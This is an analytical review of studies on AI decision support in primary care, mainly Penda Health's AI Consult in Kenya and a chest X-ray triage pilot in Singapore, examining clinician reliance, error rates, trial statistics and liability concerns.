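Obong'o and colleagues also spoke to 42 staff from eight clinics, most of them clinical officers. Seven described early scepticism or fear, including fear that the AI would replace them. Their confidence grew with training, support from colleagues and experience with the tool, which Obong'o and colleagues think probably explains much of the rise in use. Thirteen said the AI saved them time they would have spent seeking a colleague's opinion, while nine thought it could lengthen a consultation.

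Fourteen staff said the advice was accurate most of the time. Most of the mistakes they reported were easy for a Kenyan clinician to spot. For example, the AI sometimes recommended drugs that weren't available in Kenya, and it mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. A plausible but wrong diagnosis would be much harder to notice. Their growing confidence could therefore have come from seeing few obvious mistakes, which is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem.

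### Errors the clinician doesn't suspect

Clinicians chose when to use AI Consult, which they had to click to open. Obong'o and colleagues mapped how clinicians worked and found that they used the tool mainly for challenging or unclear cases and might skip it if a case looked familiar. Interviews showed more varied use. Six staff kept it for complex or ambiguous cases and ten used it occasionally, often to confirm a decision, but 18 relied on it for many kinds of task.

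Asking for help only with hard cases saves time, but it works only if clinicians know which cases are hard. Suppose 100 visits each contain a serious error, and clinicians feel unsure in only 20 of them. If they consult the AI in 90% of the visits where they feel unsure and 30% of those where they feel confident, it will review 18 + 24 = 42 of the errors. Of the 58 errors it doesn't review, 56 come from visits where the clinician felt confident. Encouraging clinicians to ask whenever they have doubts would add at most the other two to the errors it reviews.

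A more recent case at Penda shows what such an error can look like. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold. Version 2 of AI Consult, which checks the notes without being asked, prompted her to examine his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur-like whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," she said. Version 1 gave advice only on request, so she would have had to ask for a second opinion even though she thought he had a cold.

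Skipping the AI when confident can be reasonable if confidence is a good guide to accuracy. *Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection* found that physicians reading prostate scans consulted an AI less often the more confident they were. They felt very sure about most of the cases they skipped, particularly the senior radiologists. The AI barely improved the senior radiologists' accuracy, so they probably lost little by skipping it. A clinical officer who sees every kind of illness has less reason than these radiologists to assume that a case is as simple as it looks.

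Running the AI on every visit could remedy this, and Agweyu and colleagues put the computing cost at only about half a US cent per consultation. Clinicians' attention is the greater constraint, and unrequested comments on every patient could cause alert fatigue. Clinicians who ask for advice probably want it, though those at Penda often changed nothing in their notes after receiving it.

### What clinicians did with the advice

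Agweyu and colleagues had a panel of trained Kenyan doctors review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. For each visit, a reviewer compared the clinician's initial notes, the AI's first response and the final notes. A second reviewer independently checked a random tenth of the visits.

All of the reviewed visits involved the full consultation, which made up only 15% of AI Consult's use over the eight months. Clinicians preferred the one-paragraph summary, which made up 61%. One clinician told Obong’o and colleagues that the full version was better for learning and for complex cases, so the reviewed visits may have been harder than usual. The responses were also longer, which could have made good advice easier to overlook.

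The reviewers found a safety concern in the initial notes of 547 visits (37%), most often an inappropriate medicine. In 137 visits, they judged the potential harm severe or life-threatening. They found that the AI's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of visits and contained made-up or clinically inaccurate information in 3.4%. In one of those inaccurate responses, the AI misread "FGC", the clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision".

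Sometimes the advice clearly helped. One clinician diagnosed only a runny nose in a 25-year-old woman, then added anaemia to the final notes after the AI flagged it in her blood results. In another visit, the AI flagged signs of chronic constipation in a child with a cough and stomach pain, and the clinician re-examined the child and wrote a full treatment plan. AI Consult could therefore catch a problem the clinician had not suspected, but only if the clinician had clicked the button for another reason.

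Clinicians made no change in response to the AI in 917 visits (62%). Agweyu and colleagues identify 362 of these, about 40%, as cases where the AI gave beneficial guidance and the clinician did not heed it. Those look like under-reliance, but many of the others may have been sensible decisions to leave adequate notes alone. The AI suggested something new about the patient's management in 99% of visits, so a clinician who acted on every response would have changed almost every set of notes, including many with nothing seriously wrong.

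### Two different groups of 67 visits

In the safety review, clinicians changed their notes in 552 visits. According to the results section, they fully removed an initial risk in 67 of those visits (12.1%) and partly reduced it in another 51, for a total of 118 (21%). The abstract mistakenly says that the AI "fully mitigated" the risk in all 118 visits and gives that number as 12.1%.

Confusingly, 67 is also the number of visits in which harmful AI advice appeared in the final notes. These are separate counts.

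| | Fully | Partly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Initial risk reduced after the AI's advice** | 67 | 51 | 118 |
| **Harmful AI advice reflected in the final notes** | 25 | 42 | 67 |

The second row comes from 115 visits in which reviewers judged the AI's advice potentially harmful. They rated the concern major in 37 visits and minor in 78. Penda's own earlier audit of 100 cases had found no unsafe responses. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, as in the later review, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be less than one in a thousand. The two groups of reviewers were probably applying different standards, although Penda's audit also covered an earlier period.

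Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice (67 of 115, or 58%) than on beneficial advice (22%). The 22% appears to include 58 visits in which the initial notes were risky but the AI gave no helpful guidance. Without those, clinicians acted on beneficial advice in 118 of 480 visits, or about 25%. The gap is still wide, and at face value it suggests that clinicians' trust in the advice was very poorly calibrated.

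### Did the harmful advice come from the AI?

The reviewers judged that clinicians had adopted the harmful advice in the 67 visits, and in some of them the AI clearly introduced the mistake. Agweyu and colleagues describe one clinician who followed a harmful recommendation and prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic. However, their audit of the 37 major cases after the study found that most involved omissions. For instance, the AI had endorsed a wrong test or treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. The mistake then remained in the final version if the clinician left the notes unchanged.

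Agweyu and colleagues don't report how many of the 67 were of this kind. They attributed a change to the AI only if it matched the AI's response and differed from the initial notes. That rule can't show where a mistake came from if the notes never changed. The 67 visits are therefore best read as a mixture of mistakes the AI introduced and mistakes it failed to correct.

This affects the comparison between 58% and 25%. A clinician usually has to change the notes to act on beneficial advice, but can "adopt" an endorsement by doing nothing. A clinician who never read the AI's responses would score 0% for following its corrections and 100% for following its endorsements of existing errors.

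A rough calculation shows how much of the gap this could explain. Suppose that in *k* of the 115 harmful cases the AI had endorsed or overlooked an existing error, which then stayed in the notes, and that clinicians adopted the remaining harmful advice at the same 25% rate as beneficial advice. Then

$$k + 0.25 \times (115 - k) = 67$$

which gives *k* = 51, or 44% of the harmful cases. Since most of the audited major cases were omissions, that seems quite possible. Clinicians may have had no special tendency to follow bad advice. Even so, following good and bad advice equally often would still be poor calibration.

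The count of 67 has other weaknesses. A single reviewer contributed ten of the 37 major cases, and the audit found that many of the 37 were matters of judgement. Penda's quality team also checked follow-up records and incident reports and found no patient harmed as a result, although these sources might miss a harmed patient who never returned to Penda. The notes are also an imperfect record of the AI's influence. A clinician who clicked the button before finishing the notes might have written the same thing anyway, and another might have followed the advice without writing it down.

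### Approval without good calibration

If clinicians' ratings reflected the quality of the advice, harmful responses should have received many more thumbs down. At the 7.8% rate of harm found in the safety review, about 1,800 of the rated responses would have been harmful, but clinicians gave only about 120 thumbs down. Even if every thumbs down went to a harmful response, clinicians would have approved more than nine in ten harmful responses. The true figure could be lower, because clinicians may have rated mainly the responses they liked, and the shorter summaries may have contained fewer mistakes. The reviewers were somewhat less positive than the clinicians, judging 86% of responses helpful.

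Clinicians may also have given a thumbs up for different reasons, such as finding the response useful, learning something from it or seeing it agree with what they already thought. The last reason is a particular worry when the AI endorsed an error, because the clinician would have been pleased to see the decision confirmed and the response would have counted as a success.

Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinicians ignored much of the beneficial advice because poorly localised responses had made them distrust the tool. Staff did complain about such responses, but widespread distrust is hard to reconcile with 99.5% approval and rising use. Lack of time seems at least as likely an explanation, since the responses were several paragraphs long and clinicians were increasingly using the summary instead. Clinicians can also value a second opinion without planning to change anything, especially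 if they opened the tool to confirm a decision.

To tell these explanations apart, Penda could have asked clinicians in a sample of visits to record a diagnosis, a treatment plan and their confidence before clicking the button. Reviewers could then have separated advice to change the plan from advice to keep it, and checked whether clinicians accepted good changes more often than bad ones. Penda could also have run the AI silently on visits where clinicians did not click, to estimate how many errors they had been too confident to ask about.

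## Automatic AI alerts in Kenyan clinics

In January 2025 Penda introduced version 2 of AI Consult, which automatically checks the notes of every visit. It can therefore catch errors that clinicians don't suspect, but it also gives them advice they didn't ask for, sometimes about patients they think they have already dealt with.

### From a typed note to a red alert

A clinician fills in the patient's record roughly in the order of the visit, starting with the main complaint, then the clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. Each time the clinician finishes one of these fields and moves on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model's instructions include Penda's care protocols, a summary of clinical guidelines and sample responses. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason for the colour and an action for the clinician to consider.

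Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a ringing bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a pop-up. The clinician must acknowledge the pop-up before continuing but does not have to act on it. If the clinician changes the record, the software checks it again and returns a new colour.

Korom and colleagues give the example of a 17-month-old with diarrhoea. The clinician prescribed metronidazole, an antimicrobial drug, although a stool test had found no parasites. The clinician removed the prescription after a red alert flagged it as unnecessary.

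The timing of the check affects whether clinicians act on it. Penda first considered running it only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. In testing, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient by then and found it awkward to take it back, so they might not act on a correct alert because it came a few minutes late. Running the check after clinicians filled in each field mostly solved this. But some clinicians typed their prescriptions after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, and Penda had to coach them to write their notes during the visit.

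### Tuning the thresholds

Penda controlled how often each colour appeared by rewording the model's instructions and adding examples. It set the model to give a red alert when vital signs such as temperature and heart rate were missing, because a clinician can hardly choose tests or make a diagnosis without them. Early versions also gave red alerts when details of the patient's history were missing. Korom and colleagues thought it reasonable to request these details, but meeting every request would have changed clinicians' note-taking too drastically, so Penda relaxed the threshold. The colour therefore depends partly on how serious the problem is and partly on how many interruptions clinicians will tolerate.

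Testing also uncovered a fault that could have quickly caused alert fatigue. When a clinician acknowledged a red alert, the system treated this as leaving a field and rechecked the unfinished notes, which could produce another red alert. Penda's engineers stopped acknowledgements from triggering checks. They added the green tick because clinicians had been pausing in case an alert was coming. During the first month of use, staff observing clinicians found that responses were too slow, and the engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds.

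The software's speed matters because it runs often. Clinicians with the tool received 155,450 responses over 20,589 visits, or about 7.6 per visit.

### The hidden comparison and the "left in red" rate

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave version 2 to about half of its clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic. For the others, the software ran in "shadow mode": it checked their notes and stored its responses but displayed nothing. This let Penda see which alerts these clinicians would have received and how often they fixed the problem without an alert.

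To follow clinicians' responses, Penda used the "left in red" rate:

$$\text{Left-in-red rate} = \frac{\text{visits where the last response for any part of the notes was red}}{\text{all visits}}$$

The share of all visits that end red is an imperfect measure of overrides, because clinicians can lower it either by resolving red alerts or by writing notes that don't trigger them. A clinician who makes few mistakes could have a low rate while rejecting every alert. Some red responses also clear as the clinician completes the record, without any influence from the AI. In the comparison group, where clinicians saw no alerts, 45% to 50% of visits started red and about 40% ended red.

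### The 2025 study

Penda and OpenAI studied the rollout in 15 clinics with 106 clinicians. They report 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

From March, after a one-month settling-in period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it. The reported numbers needed to treat imply that the physicians found diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without.

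The physicians who rated the visits often disagreed about what counted as an error. When two of them rated the same visit, kappa was 0.23 for diagnostic errors and 0.22 for treatment errors, far below the agreement in most drug-alert studies. Random disagreement makes the exact error rates doubtful, but it would tend to hide a real difference between the groups, so it doesn't explain the result.

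A bigger worry is that the physicians graded the visits from the notes alone. AI Consult also checks the notes, and it encourages clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, a typical note had about 600 characters in the AI group and 490 in the comparison group. Some of the improvement could therefore be better documentation of the same care. Grading by OpenAI's own models showed a larger fall in treatment errors, 19% to 22%, than the physicians' grading did. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it. Clinicians had been adjusting their notes to meet one OpenAI model's criteria, and similar models then graded those notes.

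OpenAI also had an interest in the result. It makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis, and seven of the 18 authors worked there. Random allocation and blinded ratings make it hard to get a favourable result by accident or wishful thinking, but the main outcome was the quality of the written record. Patients' own reports were weaker evidence of a benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group who answered the phone said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

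In the comparison group, where clinicians could not see the AI's alerts, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate died after the AI raised several red alerts. In the AI group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after red alerts recommended giving oxygen. This happened early in the first month, when red alerts did not appear reliably and the software did not yet record whether clinicians had acknowledged them. It is unclear whether the clinician rejected the advice or never saw it.

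### Coaching and peer ranking

In the first month, 35% to 40% of visits were left in red in both groups, so displaying the alerts had made little difference. Penda reviewed the red alerts, judged them generally good, and started a campaign to make clinicians act on them. Each clinic had a "peer champion" who coached colleagues every week. Penda also sent clinicians their own left-in-red rates and showed them which tenth of their peers they fell into, and many were surprised at how they compared.

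The rate in the AI group fell to 20%, while the comparison group stayed at about 40%. The share of AI-group visits that started red also fell, from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians had learned to avoid some problems before an alert appeared. They may have learned to practice better medicine or to write notes that triggered fewer alerts.

The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards, but the intervals for the two estimates overlap, so the increase is uncertain. Coaching probably explains much of any increase, though Penda was also making the alerts faster and more reliable at about the same time. A fairer test of coaching would have given all clinicians the same improved software and coached only half of them.

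Clinicians also responded unevenly. At the 10th percentile, where a clinician left fewer visits in red than 90% of colleagues, the rate fell from 20% to zero. At the 90th percentile, it rose again towards the end of the campaign. Korom and colleagues suspect that these least responsive clinicians were generally disengaged. That is plausible, but some may have read the alerts and disagreed for good reasons.

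### Calibration or compliance?

A clinician gets the best possible left-in-red score by making every red alert disappear. Whether this helps patients depends on how often the alerts are right. The physicians' ratings provide a partial check on that, because Korom and colleagues compared them with the final colour for each part of the visit. The table shows the share of visits in which the physicians found an error.

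| Part of the visit | Left in red | Left in yellow | Left in green |
|---|---|---|---|
| **History** | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| **Tests** | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| **Diagnosis** | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| **Treatment** | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

Visits left in red were more than twice as likely to contain a diagnostic error as visits left in green, so clinicians who paid more attention to red than to yellow were right to do so. But the colours seem to have been unrelated to whether the clinician had ordered the right tests. A green tick was also weak reassurance, since one in five diagnoses and one in three treatment plans left in green were wrong.

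The physicians found no diagnostic error in just over half of the visits left in red for diagnosis. Some of those alerts may still have been valid. A plausible diagnosis that left out an important second condition could score three out of five on the physicians' scale, which did not count as an error, but AI Consult might well have turned red over the omission. Still, some visits should have stayed red. For example, one clinician complained that giving a single immediate dose of a medicine triggered a red alert for incomplete treatment. Ignoring that alert would have been correct but would have worsened the clinician's rate and ranking.

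The metric therefore rewards compliance. As long as most red alerts are right, more compliance will usually mean fewer errors, and the fall in errors after the campaign is consistent with that. But a clinician ranked on this rate has no incentive to notice when an alert is wrong, and can also clear an alert by changing what they write without changing the care. The training cases that Korom and colleagues describe had the same bias, because they showed clinicians improving care by acting on a red alert. Penda could easily have added cases in which a clinician had rightly rejected one. It could also have asked reviewers to check a sample of visits left in red and removed the justified ones from each clinician's score.

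### The 2026 randomised trial

Four days after the rollout ended, some of the researchers who had reviewed version 1's safety began a randomised trial of version 2. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the AI and 51 to work without it. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

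The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment failed if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which ones were in the AI group. Family physicians then decided which events counted as treatment failures.

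Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), which is compatible with anything from a 45% fall in the odds of failure to an 8% rise.

### Why the two results point in opposite directions

The raw percentages slightly favour the control group, while the adjusted odds ratio favours the AI group, most likely because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. The researchers randomised clinical officers rather than patients, and did not balance the groups within each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 90 and 585.

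Suppose the AI cuts treatment failures by a quarter at every clinic, but more of its patients attend a clinic where failures are common. The AI group could then have a higher overall failure rate than the group treated without it.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **High-failure clinic** | 60 of 2,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| **Low-failure clinic** | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) | 30 of 3,000 (1%) |
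| **Both clinics** | 75 of 4,000 (1.88%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The AI group does better in each clinic but worse overall, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox. The trial's adjusted analysis relies mostly on comparisons within clinics, which removes the distortion. It also allows for differences between clinical officers, so that a few officers with many patients and many failures don't dominate the result.

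The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it would be more convincing if the paper gave failure rates by clinic. The estimates favoured the AI in 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 independent successes, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a "23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. That figure comes from the adjusted odds ratio, and a reader would not guess from it that the AI group had more failures.

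The trial was also too small to be conclusive. The researchers planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from advice that clinicians could ignore. Michigan Public quotes an estimate from Bilal Mateen, a co-author, that a trial would need about 139,000 patients. That number probably applies to hospital admissions and deaths, for which the trial paper gives a similar figure. If the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 is correct, roughly 45,000 patients would be enough to detect the fall in treatment failures, based on the trial's own planning assumptions.

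### Better notes, similar decisions

The family physicians also graded the notes from 2,000 visits, and here the AI group did clearly better. Its odds of a higher rating were 74% greater for the diagnosis, 71% for the treatment plan and 68% for completeness. NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) treats these ratings as evidence of better decisions.

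The written treatment plans may overstate how much the AI improved care, because clinicians could copy its suggestions into the record. The researchers found little change in particular decisions. Among patients with a fever, 76% in the AI group received antibiotics, compared with 79% in the control group. Clinicians with the AI were no better at diagnosing high blood pressure or malnutrition, or at avoiding malaria drugs for patients without a positive test. Some of these comparisons were small, so they could have missed a real improvement. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the AI cost about 4 cents.

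Better decisions might also have little visible effect on patients. Alastair Denniston, another co-author, told NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up on their own. A child with a cold usually recovers whether or not the clinician prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic. The antibiotic may do harm, but two weeks of follow-up would rarely detect it.

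Clinicians also faced less pressure to use the advice in the trial than in the rollout. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives or enforcement to encourage uptake, whereas Penda had been coaching and ranking clinicians only weeks earlier. During the rollout, clinicians with the tool took about three minutes longer per visit. In the trial, the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, which is consistent with clinicians paying less attention to the alerts.

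Some control clinicians had probably used version 2 during the rollout and might have kept habits they learned from it. They also worked alongside colleagues who had the tool. One clinician in the earlier study had noticed that better notes were having "a ripple effect on non users of AI". Both effects would make the AI look less useful than it was. The per-protocol analysis can't correct for either effect or for low uptake. It gave the same odds ratio as the main analysis because it dropped only 33 control patients, and it kept patients whose clinicians had ignored the alerts.

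### A thousand red alerts

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 visits with red alerts. They rated the AI's advice and then judged whether the clinician had followed it. The following table uses the counts from the trial paper's flow diagram.

| Physicians' rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Definitely safe and appropriate** | 130 | 234 | 130 | 494 |
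| **Mostly safe and appropriate** | 50 | 298 | 76 | 424 |
| **Neutral** | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| **Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate** | 6 | 14 | 11 | 31 |
| **Unsafe and inappropriate** | 3 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| **Total** | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |

The physicians rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases (91.8%). Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of all cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

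Clinicians had some ability to spot bad advice. They rejected 17 of the 42 unsafe alerts outright (40%), compared with 206 of the 918 safe ones (22%). The difference is probably not due to chance, although there were only 42 unsafe alerts. But safe alerts were 22 times as common as unsafe ones, so clinicians rejected about 12 safe alerts for every unsafe one. They would have done better to follow every red alert, unless acting on unsafe advice does more than 12 times as much harm as ignoring safe advice. That is possible for a dangerous drug, but it seems unlikely on average.

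Clinicians at least partly followed 25 of the 42 unsafe alerts (60%), close to the 58% that Agweyu and colleagues found for harmful advice from version 1. They at least partly followed 78% of the safe red alerts, but had acted on only about a quarter of version 1's beneficial advice. This improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the two reviews used different definitions and red alerts concern more serious problems. The newer figures are easier to interpret in one respect, because a clinician who does nothing about a red alert doesn't count as having followed it.

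### Were the clinicians' decisions justified?

The physicians judged clinicians' responses to the advice unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases, but in most of those cases the clinicians had not rejected the advice outright.

| | Justified | Unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| **Followed fully** | 180 | 15 |
| **Followed partly** | 86 | 487 |
| **Not followed** | 18 | 214 |

In about two-thirds of the unjustified decisions, the clinician followed part of the advice. Following only part of it can be sensible when the advice is only "mostly" appropriate. Yet the physicians must have judged this unjustified in at least 212 cases with such advice, even if all 86 justified cases of partial following also involved it. Perhaps clinicians usually left out the useful part. The physicians may also have expected clinicians to act on everything that was reasonable.

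The physicians seem to have applied a fairly simple rule. Clinicians fully followed 180 safe alerts, and the physicians called the same number of fully followed alerts justified. They called the other 15 unjustified, which matches the number of neutral and unsafe alerts that clinicians fully followed. If the physicians generally treated following good advice as right and anything else as wrong, the 71.6% adds little to the ratings of the advice.

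The outright rejections are more telling, and they are good evidence of under-reliance. The physicians judged only 18 of them justified, so they considered at least 188 of the 206 rejections of safe advice unjustified. That is about one in five of all the safe red alerts. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because the physicians presumably worked from the record and could not know a clinician's unrecorded reasons.

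Advice can also be safe and appropriate without being very useful. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer whom AI Consult prompted to examine a baby's heart, told Michigan Public that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and that the rest are rarely wrong. The prompt about the baby was a yellow alert, so she could have carried on without opening it. If she had, the missed heart defect would not have counted as an ignored warning in either the left-in-red rate or the review of 1,000 alerts.

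## Two clinic pilots: chest X-ray triage and AI history-taking

Clinicians at Penda had to decide what to do after a red alert. A public clinic in Singapore instead linked each AI result to a default next step, so a doctor who kept to the usual routine was already following the AI. In Boston, a chatbot interviewed patients before their appointments, and clinicians could use or disregard its summary.

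### Two defaults in a Singapore clinic

*Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* (Kuang, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot that began in January 2025 at a polyclinic, a public primary care centre with its own X-ray service. Doctors there usually wait about an hour for a radiologist's report, and one said it could take two or three hours on busy days. Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial AI, analysed every chest X-ray first. It showed the doctor a heat map and a table of possible abnormalities, and assigned the X-ray to one of two routes.

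| AI result | Default | How the doctor could override the default |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal** | The doctor can decide straight away, and a radiologist reports by the next day | Ask for an early radiologist's report |
| **Abnormal** | A radiologist reports the same day, before the doctor decides | Act before the report arrives |

A radiologist eventually read every X-ray. Another doctor checked the next-day reports, and the clinic could recall a patient who had gone home with a missed problem.

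The defaults made it easy to act on a "normal" result and to be cautious about an "abnormal" one. They also make overrides harder to interpret. A doctor who sees pneumonia on a flagged X-ray and prescribes antibiotics at once has overridden the default but agrees with the AI. Another doctor may think the flag is wrong but follow the default and wait for the radiologist. A log of departures from the default would include the first doctor's decision but not the second doctor's disagreement with the AI.

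### The threshold

The clinic's choice of threshold determined how many X-rays took each route. *How threshold customisation affects the performance of a multiclass X-ray AI model* (Sim et al., 2026) tested the AI on 816 X-rays. At the default threshold of 0.15, the AI's sensitivity was 87.3%. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 raised sensitivity to 93.2%, with a specificity of 71.7%.

The published figures imply that about half of these X-rays were abnormal and that specificity had been about 85% at the old threshold. If so, the change caught about 24 more abnormal X-rays and wrongly flagged about 54 more normal ones. That seems worthwhile, because a false alarm usually only meant that the doctor waited for a report, as doctors did before the pilot.

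Between 8 May and 18 July 2025, the AI flagged 410 of 587 X-rays (69.8%) as abnormal. The faster route was therefore the default for fewer than a third of them, which limited how much time the AI could save. In the studies covered by *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, AI set aside an average of 42.3% of chest X-rays as normal.

### Why "normal" was easier to accept

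Kuang's team spoke to 20 of the 31 eligible doctors, ten in individual interviews and ten in focus groups. Many found the AI most useful for clearly normal X-rays, because they could send the patient home sooner. One doctor had heard at a briefing that the AI was highly sensitive and found this reassuring. Doctors were warier of abnormal results because the AI tended to "overcall certain things", and many preferred to wait for the radiologist.

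The heat map helped when it highlighted a single abnormality, but one doctor described "scratching my head" when the whole map lit up. The AI also couldn't compare an X-ray with earlier ones. If a patient's pneumonia was clearing up, the AI would still mark the area as abnormal, and the doctor would have to work out that the patient was getting better.

The AI's accuracy partly justifies the difference in trust. National Healthcare Group's *Reducing Time to Clinical Decision (TCD) after Chest X-Ray in NHGP* (2025) reports that 87.1% of normal results and 75.0% of abnormal results were correct. Normal results were more reliable, but about one in eight was still wrong. At that rate, about 23 of the 177 X-rays that the AI cleared between May and July would have been abnormal. Recalls at the clinic did not increase, so many of the missed abnormalities were probably either minor or caught by doctors.

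Doctors who were confident in reading X-rays valued the AI more. Some already acted before the radiologist reported, and the AI helped them do so faster. Less confident doctors preferred to wait for the report. At Penda, by contrast, clinicians used the first version of AI Consult mainly when they were unsure. This is probably because Penda's tool offered advice, while the Singapore tool mainly let doctors skip the wait, which they would do only if fairly sure of the X-ray. The Singapore pattern is reassuring if the confident doctors were also better at reading X-rays, but the study didn't test their skill.

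The radiologist's later report made it easier for everyone to trust the AI. One doctor called it "a safety net for all of us", and another was comfortable using the AI for a first triage because a radiologist would double-check. These doctors trusted the AI and the radiologist's check together, and they might rely on the AI much less if the clinic removed the radiologist.

### What the interviews leave uncounted

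The interviews don't measure how often doctors overrode either default. Kuang and colleagues don't report how many of the 177 normal results doctors sent for early review, or how many of the 410 abnormal ones they acted on early. Doctors may also have held back criticism of the pilot because the interviewer was a fellow physician and the colleague who oversaw the pilot sat in on two sessions.

The clinic's timing data give a better idea of what doctors did. According to National Healthcare Group, the average time to a decision after an X-ray fell by 21.7 minutes (64.8%) for normal results, which implies a fall from about 33 minutes to 12. Doctors must have acted on many of these before the radiologist reported. (Even 33 minutes is shorter than the usual hour's wait for a report, perhaps because some doctors already relied on their own reading.)

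For abnormal results, the time fell by only 5.6 minutes (17.1%). Some doctors may have acted early on obvious findings, or radiologists may have reported faster. Several doctors thought reporting had sped up, but the AI-sorted list was not yet the radiologists' default, so they may not have been reading flagged X-rays first. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* that reading flagged X-rays first had no significant effect on the lung cancer pathway for patients referred by British primary care. That pathway involves many later steps, though, so the result is weak evidence about same-day decisions in Singapore.

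The clinic could probably estimate its override rates by comparing the time of each decision with the time of the radiologist's report. The reports would also show how often the AI was right when doctors departed from the default.

### Legal responsibility

Some of the Singapore doctors worried about their legal position if they relied on the AI and turned out to be wrong. One said a process still "under trial" would not help in a defence. Another said that without radiologists, all the responsibility would fall unfairly on the family doctor. Kuang's team thought sharing responsibility with radiologists had kept these worries fairly mild.

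Clinicians elsewhere have had the opposite fear, that they would face legal action if they went against an AI's recommendation. *Exploring Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care* (Bogdanffy, Mundzic and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 interview and discussion studies with 238 clinicians in six countries, and found this fear in several of the studies.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) had participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who was harmed after her doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice to use a standard or non-standard chemotherapy dose. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The participants included members of the public in the United States, where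 juries usually decide malpractice cases, and physicians in Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | 1,202 US adults | 1,358 German adults | 248 German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | Standard, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| **Standard** | Non-standard, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| **Non-standard** | Non-standard, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
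| **Non-standard** | Standard, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, presumably a misprint.)

Among US adults, the AI's support raised the doctor's rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave. Among German physicians, it raised the rating more when the dose was non-standard (0.76 points) than when it was standard (0.24). All three groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose, so doctors have some reason to fear going against an AI when it recommends usual care.

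The results give less support to the fear of following an AI. None of the groups rated accepting non-standard advice significantly differently from rejecting it. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had already found this pattern among 2,000 US adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

The Singapore pilot is probably closest to the experiment's scenario of accepting non-standard advice, because sending a patient home before the radiologist reports departs from usual practice. If so, a doctor who followed the AI would face no clear penalty. But the AI in the experiment was an established hospital tool, so the results don't address the worry about a process still under trial. A cancer dose is also very different from a missed shadow on an X-ray, and the experiment's participants weren't applying Singapore law.

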